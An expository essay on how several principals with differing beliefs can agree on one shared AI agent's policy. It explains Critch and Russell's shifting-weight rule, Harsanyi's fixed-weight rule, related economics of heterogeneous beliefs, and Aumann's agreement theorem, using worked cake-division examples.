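# Common priors and persistent disagreement when several parties design one agent

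## The question and the ideas it needs

A *shared agent* is one machine that acts on behalf of several parties. A couple might buy a domestic robot together, a team might run one office assistant, and two states might deploy one powerful AI system instead of two rival ones. A *principal* is a party that the agent serves and that has a say in its design. Before the agent starts work, the principals must agree on its *policy*, a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions.

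Principals usually want different things from the machine, and they may also disagree about what is likely to happen in the world. Suppose two states share a system that guards their computer networks, and one expects the next serious attack to hit banks while the other expects it to hit power stations. Even if both want every attack stopped, they will still disagree about where the system should keep watch.

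Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, derived the form that a good policy must take when the principals hold different beliefs. Critch (2017) did this first in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, followed by Critch and Russell (2017) in *Servant of Many Masters*. Both papers allow the principals to disagree about the facts, but require that they know what the others believe, know that the others know it, and have stopped changing their minds in response. This raises the question of whether principals must hold the same beliefs, or merely know each other's, or have finished revising them, before they can choose a policy well.

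Critch cares about this question because, he argues, parties who cannot agree on a policy will use separate machines instead. A household would then have robots working against each other, and states could enter an arms race that leaves each side less time to make its system safe.

### Beliefs and evidence

A *prior* is the set of probabilities a person holds before updating on a particular body of evidence, and a *posterior* is the set she holds afterward. The same probabilities can therefore be a posterior relative to last year's evidence and a prior relative to next year's.

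Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other. It is simplest in terms of odds, where odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of three in four:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob are waiting for a cake that will turn out either red or green. This version adds invented neighbours. Alice and Bob both start at even odds, 1 to 1. A neighbour who has seen the cake, and who names the right colour nine times in ten, tells Alice it is red. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so her odds become 9 to 1, or 90% for red. A different neighbour, equally reliable, tells Bob it is green, so his odds become 1 to 9, or 10% for red. Each now has *private evidence*, which the other has not seen.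 If they shared their evidence, and if the two neighbours make their mistakes independently, the factors of 9 and 1/9 would cancel and both would return to 50%.

Now suppose neither Alice nor Bob has heard from a neighbour. Alice has always thought the cake likely to be red, at odds of 9 to 1, and Bob has always thought it unlikely, at 1 to 9, so they have no evidence to share. If a neighbour then tells both of them that the cake is red, and they agree on how reliable he is, both multiply their odds by the same factor. If that factor is 9, Alice goes to 81 to 1 and Bob to 1 to 1. Her odds are still 81 times his, as they were before the news.

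An outsider who heard only "90%" and "10%" could not tell these two histories apart. In the history with neighbours, Alice and Bob have a *common prior*, meaning a single probability distribution from which everyone's current beliefs follow by updating on private evidence. Honest conversation would have ended their disagreement. In the history without neighbours, they have no common prior, and conversation would not help because they have no private evidence to share.

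### What counts as choosing well

A *utility* is a number attached to an outcome, such that a person prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility (the average of the numbers, weighted by her probabilities). Critch and Russell give Alice a utility of 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for the whole. Bob values his own share in the same way, and neither cares about the colour. Alice therefore prefers half a cake for certain, with a utility of 20, to an even chance of the whole cake or none, with an expected utility of 15.

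Alice and Bob's robot will look at the cake and then give all of it to Alice, give all of it to Bob, or split it equally. With two possible colours and three actions, there are nine possible policies, not counting randomized ones. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. The table shows five of the policies, with each principal's expected utility according to their own beliefs. The figures in the first two rows are Critch and Russell's, and the rest are calculated from the same numbers.

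| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve it | Halve it | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| All to Alice | Halve it | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Bob | All to Alice | 3 | 3 |

A policy is *ex ante Pareto optimal* if, judged before the agent acts and by each principal's own beliefs, no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Always halving the cake fails this test, because Alice and Bob would both prefer the policy in the second row, which is in effect a bet on the colour. The policies in the second, third and fourth rows all pass. The test is weak, as the fourth row shows. Critch points out that serving one party and disregarding the other is Pareto optimal, and that no two nations would be expected to agree to it.

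The phrase "by each principal's own beliefs" matters because no single probability makes both figures right. Alice's 27 requires red to have a probability of 90%, and Bob's 27 requires it to have a probability of 10%.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this point with a duel. Two gentlemen can fight or back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Both will prefer to fight if each is at least 85% sure of winning, which is possible only because their beliefs contradict each other. Gilboa and colleagues call such agreement "spurious unanimity", a term from Philippe Mongin, and deny that it gives society a reason to favour the duel.

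Their target is a society that has to form its own preferences on behalf of its members. Principals who negotiate a contract are in a different position, because each can walk away and will decide whether to do so by his own beliefs alone. A policy that looks bad by those beliefs may never come into force, which is a fair reason to use the ex ante standard for shared agents. But the duel is still a problem. If each gentleman learned how confident the other was, one or both might reconsider, and then the agreement to fight would rest on opinions that the parties were about to give up.

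### Common knowledge

A fact is *common knowledge* among a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example in which each student arrives at a class already knowing that the instructor will be late, but may think she is the only one who knows. Everyone knows the fact, but it is not common knowledge until one student says aloud that the instructor told him he would be late.

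The extra layers can change what people do. The same article describes a picnic, which is easiest to follow with two messy diners. Each has barbecue sauce on her face and can see the other's face but not her own, so each already knows that at least one person is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone messy has wiped her face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both messy diners reach for a napkin at the second. Each has reasoned that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring. Neither could have worked out that she was messy before the cook spoke, even though he told them nothing about faces that they didn't already know.

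The layers matter in a similar way for Alice and Bob. Suppose each has overheard the other's forecast, and neither noticed the other listening. Each knows both numbers, but Alice can't tell how to interpret Bob's 10% because she doesn't know whether he has heard her 90%. If he has, he considered her opinion and found no reason to change his forecast, but if he hasn't, he may well change it when he does.

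A group is in a *belief equilibrium* when each principal knows what the others believe and does not want to update further. A difference in beliefs that remains in that state is a *persistent disagreement*.

### Four assumptions that look alike

"The parties have common priors" and "the parties have common knowledge of their priors" are different claims. There are four assumptions to distinguish. In the first three cases below, Alice and Bob have read the robot's policy aloud to each other, so the policy is common knowledge.

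1. *The parties have the same prior.* This fails, while the other three hold, if Alice has always put red at 90% and Bob at 10%, neither has any evidence, and both have said all this to each other's faces.
2. *The parties' priors, the same or not, are common knowledge.* This fails, while the other three hold, if each of them privately thought red exactly as likely as green, neither ever mentioned it, and they then opened the box together and saw a red cake. Both are now certain of the colour and each can see that the other is, but neither knows where the other started.
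3. *The parties' current beliefs are common knowledge.* This fails, while the other three hold, if they openly agree on even odds and Alice then looks under the lid by herself. Bob knows where she began. He no longer knows what she thinks.
4. *The machine's policy is common knowledge.* This fails, while the other three hold, if Alice and Bob agree openly about the cake but only Alice has read the final version of the robot's software.

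The assumptions are not entirely independent. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be the same. So if Alice's 90% and Bob's 10% are common knowledge, the first assumption must have failed. Anyone who believes that rational people always share a prior will therefore find the cake example strange, though this is not a defect in its set-up.

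Some of the literature, including some careful work, makes these assumptions hard to tell apart. Critch's paper and the joint paper with Russell both make the third assumption but use different names for the beliefs involved. Critch writes that the players have common knowledge of one another's "posterior". Critch and Russell write of common knowledge of the principals' beliefs at the moment the agent is created, and call those beliefs "priors". "Prior" is correct in the later paper, since the principals hold these beliefs before the agent has observed anything, but a reader could easily think it refers to the second assumption or even the first.

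Elsewhere in his paper, Critch describes the favourable case as one in which the players have common knowledge of each other's "priors and observations". This is a stronger condition, because Bob's prior and observations together determine his posterior, but his posterior alone does not reveal either of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a research fellow, also used the stronger wording when it announced the result. According to MIRI's *New paper*, realistic parties lack common knowledge of each other's priors and observations. That is surely true, but it does not quite show that they fail to meet the weaker condition the theorem needs.

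Economists have mostly encountered the first assumption alongside the others because so much of game theory starts from a common prior, but logic doesn't require combining them. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* drops the common prior, keeps common knowledge, and argues that one can still prove limits on what may happen. The two 2017 papers on shared agents take a similar approach.

### Harsanyi's fixed-weight rule

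The obvious way to program a machine for several people is to add up what they want. The best-known argument for doing so is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi supposed that every individual maximises expected utility, and that society, or a planner who acts for it, does so too. He added a modest condition, roughly that if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the planner. It follows that the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals'.

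As an instruction to a shared agent, this is the *fixed-weight rule*: each principal has a weight that never changes, and the agent always takes the action that maximises the weighted sum of the principals' utilities. The theorem leaves the weights for the principals to bargain over. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, halving the cake scores 20 and giving all of it to one of them scores 15, so the robot halves it. If one principal's weight were above two-thirds, the robot would give that principal the whole cake, whatever its colour.

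Harsanyi's individuals choose among lotteries with given probabilities. As Gilboa and colleagues put it, his framework presupposes that everyone agrees on those probabilities, so people differ only in their preferences. This assumption is harmless for a roulette wheel. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, give harder cases, such as a hypothetical war or financial crisis in 2060, where it is not clear that an objective probability exists. They also note that Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when individuals hold different beliefs.

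Critch and Russell derive a shifting-weight rule for principals whose beliefs differ. The rule multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent has observed. When the principals have the same beliefs, it reduces to the fixed-weight rule.

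## The model of a shared agent and what it assumes

The shifting-weight rule follows from a small model. Two principals agree on one policy, a machine carries it out for a fixed number of steps, and each principal judges the policy by their own beliefs and their own utility. Three papers prove the same theorem about this model: one by Critch, one by Critch and Russell, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* by Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), which also tries the rule out on a simple simulated agent. All three work with two principals and note that the result extends to more.

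### Two outlooks on one task

Each principal's view of the machine's task takes the form of a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully see. Take the two governments that share a system to guard their computer networks. One government's POMDP would consist of:

- the possible *states* of the world, such as which networks attackers have entered;
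- the *actions* open to the machine, such as inspecting the banks or the power stations;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the machine's action;
- the *observations* the machine might receive, such as an alarm, and the probability of each one in each state;
- a utility for every complete sequence of states;
- the number of steps before the process ends.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and the latest action. "Partially observable" means that the machine receives alarms but does not observe the attackers directly.

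The probabilities in a principal's POMDP represent what that principal believes, and the utility represents what they want. The two POMDPs must be *compatible*, meaning they have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. Everything else can differ, including the possible states. For example, one government may think the danger comes from criminals while the other may blame faulty software, as long as they agree on which alarms the machine can receive and what it can do about them.

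A principal's utility depends on the whole sequence of states and does not have to be a sum of rewards for each step. A principal can therefore care about patterns over time, such as that no attack ever lasts longer than a day. The machine remembers everything it has observed and done, and at each step its policy uses this history to assign a probability to each possible next action.

Once the principals have a policy π in front of them, each can work out how likely any course of events is. Principal j starts with the probability of the first state and then multiplies in three factors for every step:

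Pⱼ(observation | state) × π(action | history) × Pⱼ(next state | state, action)

The middle factor has no j because the model assumes that the policy is common knowledge. Both principals therefore agree about what the machine would do after any given history, even if they disagree about the world.

### From two outlooks to one rule

The proof has four short steps. The first lets the machine randomise. Before it observes anything, it may choose between two policies at random, and it then follows the chosen one permanently. If Alice expects 27 from one policy and 29 from the other, she expects 28 from a fair coin toss between them, and Bob's expectations average in the same way.

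Each policy can be plotted as a point, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Because of the lottery, every point on the straight line between two attainable points is also attainable, so the attainable points form a convex shape, meaning one without dents or holes. In the cake example the shape is a polygon, and five of the nine non-random policies are corners on its upper right edge. The next step explains the last column of the table. The 27s are Critch and Russell's, and the other figures follow from their example by arithmetic.

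| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Best when Alice's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | below 5.3% |
| Halve it | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 5.3% to 18.2% |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 18.2% to 81.8% |
| All to Alice | Halve it | 29 | 18 | 81.8% to 94.7% |
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | above 94.7% |

The second step is geometric. At any point on the outer edge of a convex shape, one can lay a ruler against the shape so that all of it lies on one side. On the upper right edge, the tilt of the ruler corresponds to a pair of weights, w₁ for Alice and w₂ for Bob, neither of them negative and together equal to 1. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some such pair, it maximises

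w₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility)

This resembles Harsanyi's rule, and the weights in it do not change. They apply to the utility each principal expects from the whole policy, calculated from that principal's own probabilities before the machine has observed anything. The fixed-weight rule instead applies the weights again each time the machine acts. The two procedures give different results when the principals' beliefs differ.

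Whether the "if and only if" holds depends on the definition of Pareto optimality. Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is strictly better for both principals, as do Desai and colleagues. Critch and Russell use the stricter and more common definition, which also rules out a policy if another is better for one principal and no worse for the other. The definitions can give different results when one principal has a weight of zero. Suppose the robot also has a biscuit that only Bob wants. If all the weight is on Alice, giving her the cake and binning the biscuit scores as well as giving her the cake and Bob the biscuit. Binning it is Pareto optimal by the weak definition, since Alice gains nothing from the alternative, but not by the strict one. Critch and Russell's version of the result is therefore slightly wrong at zero weights. This is easily fixed by requiring both weights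 to be positive. The equivalence then holds for the strict definition because the shape has only finitely many corners.

The third step turns the weights into probabilities. It uses a single decision process that begins with the toss of a weighted coin, which the machine never sees. The coin lands on Alice's side with probability w₁, in which case the world behaves as Alice believes it does and the machine's payoff is Alice's utility. Otherwise the world behaves as Bob believes, and the payoff is Bob's utility. The machine's expected payoff in this process equals the weighted sum above, so a policy is Pareto optimal for the two principals if and only if it is optimal for the process. The formal definition in the two 2017 papers mistakenly counts the weight a second time in the observation probabilities. Desai and colleagues define the process correctly.

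The last step applies what is already known about single processes. By the mathematician Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, the machine should at each step take the action with the best expected payoff, given what has happened so far and given that it will go on acting well. In the invented process, what has happened so far is evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the machine's posterior probability that the coin landed on a principal's side is proportional to that principal's weight times the probability they gave to the observations. The machine should therefore choose its next action to maximise

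w₁ · P₁(observations | do(actions)) · E₁[U₁ | history, next action]
+ w₂ · P₂(observations | do(actions)) · E₂[U₂ | history, next action]

Here E₁[U₁ | …] is the utility Alice would expect if she knew the history and the next action, and E₂[U₂ | …] is the same for Bob. Judea Pearl's "do" notation means that the actions are set rather than observed, so the machine's own choices do not count as evidence for or against anyone's beliefs.

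This is the shifting-weight rule. The machine also values each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the machine has observed. The ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's starts at w₁ to w₂, and each observation multiplies it by a likelihood ratio. Suppose the machine sees three cakes, which both principals regard as independent, and they come out red, red and green. Alice's weight relative to Bob's is multiplied by 9, multiplied by 9 again and then divided by 9.

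Strictly, a Pareto optimal policy has to obey the formula only after histories it could bring about, because what the machine would do after an action it never takes does not affect anyone's expected utility. All three statements of the theorem omit this qualification, but the omission has no practical importance.

The machine in this model updates as if it were learning which principal is right, both about the world and about what is worth pursuing. Critch warns against taking this literally and calls the coin "merely a fiction" that ties each principal's beliefs about the world to that principal's goals. Alice may see her forecast about the cake and her wish to eat it as separate matters. The rule still gives her wish more weight when her forecast does well, because otherwise she and Bob would have missed a deal they both wanted.

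If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are equal after every history. This common factor cancels, and the machine maximises the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ under the shared beliefs. This is the fixed-weight rule, so Harsanyi's formula is a special case of the theorem. The weights can also stay constant even when beliefs differ. For example, the two governments might disagree about the attackers' motives but expect exactly the same alarms whatever the machine does. No alarm would then shift the weights, although the machine would still have to calculate each government's expected utility using that government's own beliefs.

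### The cake example worked through

Suppose Alice and Bob, with their opposite 90% forecasts, start with equal weights of ½. The robot lifts the lid and sees a red cake. Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot's three actions then score as follows.

| Action after seeing red | Alice's part | Bob's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
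| Halve it | 0.45 × 20 = 9 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 10 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

The robot gives the whole cake to Alice. If the cake is green, the robot gives all of it to Bob, by the same calculation with the names swapped. Alice and Bob each valued this bet at 27.

Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights can produce this result. Let r be Alice's fixed weight. Neither principal cares about the colour, so a fixed-weight robot has no reason to act on it. It always gives the cake to Bob if r is below one-third, always halves it if r is between one-third and two-thirds, and always gives it to Alice if r is above two-thirds. At r = 1/3 the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could let the colour break the tie. Even this could not reproduce the bet, because Alice would never get more than half the cake and so would expect 20 at most.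 At r = 2/3 the same is true of Bob.

Fixed weights can still lead to a Pareto optimal policy. If r is above two-thirds, the robot always feeds Alice, which is Pareto optimal. At exactly two-thirds, with the right tie-breaking, it can reach the policy worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob. The fixed-weight rule fails in the middle of the range, where it treats the two principals roughly alike. Two parties of similar bargaining power would probably want a weight in that range.

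The bet also depends on how far apart the principals' beliefs are. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Alice gives red a probability of p, and Bob gives green the same probability. After a red cake, Alice's share of the total weight is p and Bob's is 1 − p. Giving her everything scores 30p, and halving the cake scores 20p + 20(1 − p) = 20, so the robot gives the whole cake to the better forecaster only if p is more than two-thirds. If p is 0.6, the weights still shift from 50/50 to 60/40, but giving the better forecaster everything scores only 18, so the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. Alice and Bob also prefer halving in this case, since each expects 0.6 × 30 = 18 from the bet and 20 from halving.

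The threshold is two-thirds because half a cake is worth two-thirds as much as a whole one. If half were worth only 15, any disagreement would have led to a bet.

When the principals are not equally confident, the rule can leave one of them worse off than an even split would. Suppose Alice is only 60% sure of red while Bob is still 90% sure of green, and they again start with equal weights. The weights are then 6 to 1 in Alice's favour after a red cake and 9 to 4 in Bob's favour after a green one. Both ratios exceed 2 to 1, so the robot bets. Bob expects 27 from this policy by his own beliefs, but Alice expects only 18 by hers. The policy is Pareto optimal, but Alice would reject it if she could get an even split by doing so.

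Critch acknowledges that the theorem does not account for what each party would get if the talks failed, known as the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. A slightly higher starting weight for Alice, 9/17 or about 53%, would help here. When the cake is green, the robot would then be indifferent between halving it and giving it all to Bob. If it tossed a fair coin between the two, Alice would expect 22 and Bob 22.5, and both would prefer that to an even split. But the weights alone do not determine that the robot will toss a fair coin. Critch lists this as a second limitation, since when several policies tie, the rule narrows the choice to a stretch of the edge but does not pick out a point on it.

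In Critch and Russell's version of the example, Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of the cake. In the other two papers, they agree that there will be a cake but disagree about whether the robot's sensors will show it with a red or green tint. The numbers are the same in both versions because the weights depend only on how likely each principal thought the observation was.

### What the principals must know about each other

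The proof starts from two POMDPs and holds for any compatible pair. It does not use anything Alice knows about Bob's beliefs. A trusted engineer who had questioned Alice and Bob separately could carry out every step without telling either what the other believed.

Even so, Critch, both alone and with Russell, describes the assumption that the principals' beliefs are common knowledge as "critical". Their reason concerns the negotiation rather than the algebra. While the principals bargain, each should expect to learn something from the other's opinions. On their reading, assuming common knowledge of beliefs means assuming that this learning has finished and that the principals are in a belief equilibrium.

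This assumption is critical to using the theorem because the proof ranks policies by the beliefs in the two POMDPs, and the principals must still hold those beliefs when they decide whether to sign. Suppose instead that Alice would drop from 90% to 50% for red if she learned that Bob was 90% sure of green. She would then value the bet at 15, not 27, and would rather have half the cake. The theorem would still be true of the original beliefs, but Alice would no longer hold them.

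A footnote in both 2017 papers states a weaker condition. In Critch and Russell's wording, "It is enough to assume the principals have reached a 'persistent disagreement'", provided the agent cannot mediate it. This suggests that the beliefs need only be stable, and that common knowledge is one way to guarantee this. The footnote does not define mediation, but the natural reading is that a disagreement fails the test if the agent could shrink it, for example by passing on evidence that only one principal has. Helping principals attain common knowledge, or removing the need to assume it, is left for future work. Critch also suggests that a principal might give up some weight in exchange for information.

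The wording of the assumption changed from paper to paper, along with some of the other details.

| | What the principals commonly know about beliefs | Definition of Pareto optimality | What Alice and Bob disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Each other's "posterior" | Weak | What the sensors will show |
| Critch and Russell | Beliefs at the agent's creation, called "priors" | Strict | The colour of the cake |
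| Desai and colleagues | Nothing in general, but everything in the cake example | Weak | What the sensors will show |

The two 2017 papers differ in vocabulary, but the change in 2018 is larger. Desai and colleagues use the phrase "common knowledge assumption" only for the policy. Their main text drops the passage about a critical assumption and the footnote about persistent disagreement without giving a reason. In the cake example, however, Alice and Bob still have common knowledge of "all these facts", which include each other's forecasts.

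The 2018 theorem omits an assumption stated in the earlier work, but it is no more general, because the earlier proofs never used that assumption. Dropping it removed the explanation of when the principals' beliefs are fit to use. Someone who read only the 2018 paper could reasonably conclude that two governments can write down their forecasts without comparing them, give both to a designer and get a policy that neither will regret signing. The theorem does not guarantee such a policy.

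The model makes other simplifications, and Critch acknowledges most of them. Someone has to supply the machine with each principal's beliefs and utilities, and either principal may gain by misreporting them. The model also separates the machine cleanly from its environment, which Critch considers highly inappropriate for software that others could copy or simulate. The principals play no active part once the machine has started, although Critch and Russell remark that real principals usually go on living in the world where their agent acts. These limits would remain even if Alice and Bob disagreed only about who should get the cake.

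### The same rule in economics

Economists had found much of this earlier, while studying how people with different beliefs share risks. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) considered groups whose members must make a common decision under uncertainty and divide the payoff. The members could differ in their risk tolerance and in the probabilities they assigned. Wilson wanted to know whether such a group could act like a single person, with one surrogate utility and one surrogate set of probabilities.

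Part of Wilson's answer concerned linear contracts, under which each member's payment rises in a straight line with the group's payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this part in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showing that linear contracts are sufficient but not generally necessary for a syndicate to exist among people with differing beliefs. The hidden coin in the shared-agent proof gets around Wilson's problem without quite solving it. It turns two principals into one decision-maker, but that decision-maker's beliefs and goals both depend on the same imaginary toss.

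A closer parallel is in the work of the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley on financial markets. Their survey, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describes an economy in which traders with different beliefs divide a single consumption good at each date. As with a shared agent, every Pareto optimal division maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, each calculated by the trader's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob are two such traders and are equally patient, the condition for an optimal division after any history of events is

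(Alice's marginal utility) / (Bob's marginal utility) = (w₂ / w₁) × P₂(history) / P₁(history)

Marginal utility is the value of a little more consumption, and it falls as a person consumes more. If Alice gave the actual history a higher probability than Bob did, the right-hand side is smaller, so her marginal utility must be lower relative to his, which means she must be consuming more. The weights of a shared agent depend on the same likelihood ratio.

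Because Alice and Bob's robot has only three actions, a shift in the weights changes its choice only if the shift is large enough. If the robot could instead cut the cake anywhere, and each principal's utility were the logarithm of their share, the formula would give each a share equal to their shifted weight. Suppose the starting weights were equal, and Alice thought the cake had a 60% chance of being red while Bob thought 40%. Alice would then get 60% of a red cake, whereas the original robot would make the same choice as if they had agreed.

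QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* works through this logarithmic case for two people and a central planner. After any history, the planner's weight on the first person equals the posterior probability that a Bayesian would give that person's model of the world, starting from a prior equal to the person's original weight. Desai and colleagues' formula for the hidden coin is the same. If the two people have identical beliefs, the division never changes, as under Harsanyi's rule.

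When people can trade claims on every possible event, competitive markets lead to a Pareto optimal division without a planner, and wealth moves towards those whose forecasts do better. In Blume and Easley's logarithmic example, each event multiplies the ratio of two traders' wealth by the ratio of the probabilities they had assigned to it.

Economists have mostly studied the long-run outcome. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied an economy in which some traders forecast correctly and found that, allowing for differences in patience, every trader who survives in the long run also forecasts correctly. According to Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, survival in any Pareto optimal allocation depends only on beliefs and on how much people discount the future. This result can fail where people cannot insure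 against every event. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems, about when a trader's wealth share must fall to zero.

Neither Critch and Russell nor Desai and colleagues cite this literature. Critch and Russell describe their rule as a novel form of objective, which is only partly fair because the literature had already linked optimal sharing to likelihood ratios. They add a machine whose actions change the world and what it will observe next, and principals who can care about anything that happens, not just their own consumption. A system for guarding networks needs this extension.

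Like the shared-agent model, the economic models assume disagreement. Blume and Easley say they chose to leave out how traders learn from one another. They defend this partly on the grounds that people in well-developed financial markets may trade much faster than they learn. That defence does not apply to a shared agent, because its principals sign once, after talks in which each has ample opportunity to hear what the other expects and consider why.

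## How knowing another's opinion changes one's own

Bob's 10% gives Alice a reason to revise her own forecast only if he may have based it on evidence, such as a tip from a neighbour. In that case, she should take his number into account even if he never mentions the neighbour.

Negotiators can reveal their beliefs without stating them. Suppose Alice proposes that the robot give her the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, and Bob accepts at once. She can infer that he is confident the cake is green, and she may start to wonder what he knows. Critch expects bargainers' beliefs to change in response to each other's behaviour, which would include offers like this one.

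Each change of mind can prompt another, because Bob can learn from Alice's new forecast too. A belief equilibrium is a point where this stops. Critch suggests that one could look for such a point directly. Each principal would state their belief as a function of the other's, and a fixed-point theorem would then give a stable pair of beliefs. He adds that it is unclear what to do if there are several such pairs.

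As an invented example, suppose Alice promises to average her original 90% with whatever Bob ends up believing, and Bob promises to do the same with his original 10%. The only stable pair of opinions is about 63% for Alice and 37% for Bob. With equal starting weights, that difference is too small for the robot to bet on, so it would halve the cake. But if each promised to adopt the other's final opinion, every shared number from 0% to 100% would be stable, and the method would not determine which one they reach.

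These rules are arbitrary. A Bayesian who heard Bob say 10% would ask how likely he was to say that if the cake were red, and how likely if it were green. When both people reason this way from the same prior, we can prove where their opinions must end up.

### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of different posteriors for an event. The proof relies on *information partitions*. A person's partition divides the possible states of the world into groups. She can tell which group contains the true state, but she can't distinguish the states within that group.

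Suppose a baker has twelve cakes, three of them red, and picks one at random. Alice sees the size of its box and Bob sees the colour of its ribbon. Both have read the baker's list, which shows how the twelve cakes are packed.

| | White ribbon | Blue ribbon |
|---|---|---|
| Small box | 1 red, 1 green | 2 green |
| Medium box | 1 red, 2 green | 1 green |
| Large box | 3 green | 1 red |

The rows are Alice's groups and the columns are Bob's. In every row, one cake in four is red, so Alice gives red a probability of 1/4 whatever size of box she sees. Two of the eight cakes with white ribbons are red, and one of the four with blue ribbons is red, so Bob's probability is also 1/4 in every case. Anyone who has read the list can work this out, so both opinions are common knowledge before either of them speaks.

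It could not have been common knowledge that Alice says 1/4 and Bob says 1/2, because the two numbers require different counts of red cakes in the same list. Alice's number is common knowledge only if she would give it for every box size, which requires a quarter of the twelve cakes, or three, to be red. Bob's is common knowledge only if he would give it for both ribbons, which requires half of them, or six, to be red.

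The general proof is the same count with probabilities instead of cakes. Let M be the smallest set of states that includes the true one and consists of whole groups of Alice's and also of whole groups of Bob's. M represents what they commonly know. Neither of them thinks a state outside M is possible, neither thinks that the other might think so, and so on. If Alice's posterior for an event E is common knowledge, it has the same value, a, in each of her groups inside M. Multiplying a by the probability of each group and adding up the results gives

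P(E and M) = a × P(M), so a = P(E | M)

The same sum over Bob's groups shows that his posterior is also P(E | M), so the two posteriors are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives this proof for a finite number of states. The common prior matters only at the end, where P must be the same for both people.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely cakes, of which numbers 1 and 4 are red, and the baker has picked number 1. Alice can tell only whether the cake is one of the first two or one of the last two, so she narrows it down to cakes 1 and 2 and says the probability that it is red is 1/2. Bob can tell only whether it is number 4, so he narrows it down to cakes 1, 2 and 3 and says 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability.

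They lack the next layer of knowledge, because Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his probability. As far as Bob knows, the cake might be number 3. If it were, Alice couldn't rule out number 4, so she wouldn't know whether Bob was at 1/3 or certain of red.

Now suppose Bob says "one third" aloud. Alice already knew this, but it is now public that the cake is not number 4. If it were number 3, she would now be sure it was green. When she repeats that her probability is 1/2, Bob can rule out number 3, and his probability becomes 1/2 as well.

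### How a conversation reaches agreement

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people who share a prior and have finite information partitions will eventually agree on the probability of an event if they take turns announcing their current probabilities and revising them. When Alice announces her probability, Bob rules out every state in which she would have announced a different one. Alice does the same with his reply.

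Here is a longer conversation, in which the baker has sixteen cakes and a third colour of ribbon.

| | White ribbon | Blue ribbon | Gold ribbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small box | 3 red, 1 green | none | 2 green |
| Large box | 5 green | 5 red | none |

The baker has picked a cake in a small box with a white ribbon. As before, Alice sees the box and Bob sees the ribbon.

1. Alice says 1/2, because three of the six cakes in small boxes are red. She would have said the same about a large box, so Bob learns nothing.
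2. Bob says 1/3, because three of the nine cakes with white ribbons are red. A blue ribbon would have made him certain of red and a gold one certain of green, so Alice learns that the ribbon is white.
3. Alice now knows both the box and the ribbon, and says 3/4.
4. Bob works out that the box is small, since Alice would have said 0 if it were large. He says 3/4 too.

Alice raised her probability from 1/2 to 3/4 when she heard Bob's, even though his was only 1/3, because it ruled out the gold ribbon, which would have meant a green cake. Averaging the two probabilities would have lowered hers instead.

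The conversation has to end because there are only finitely many states that announcements can publicly rule out. Once a full round rules out nothing, each person would give the same number in every state that is still publicly possible. Both numbers are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

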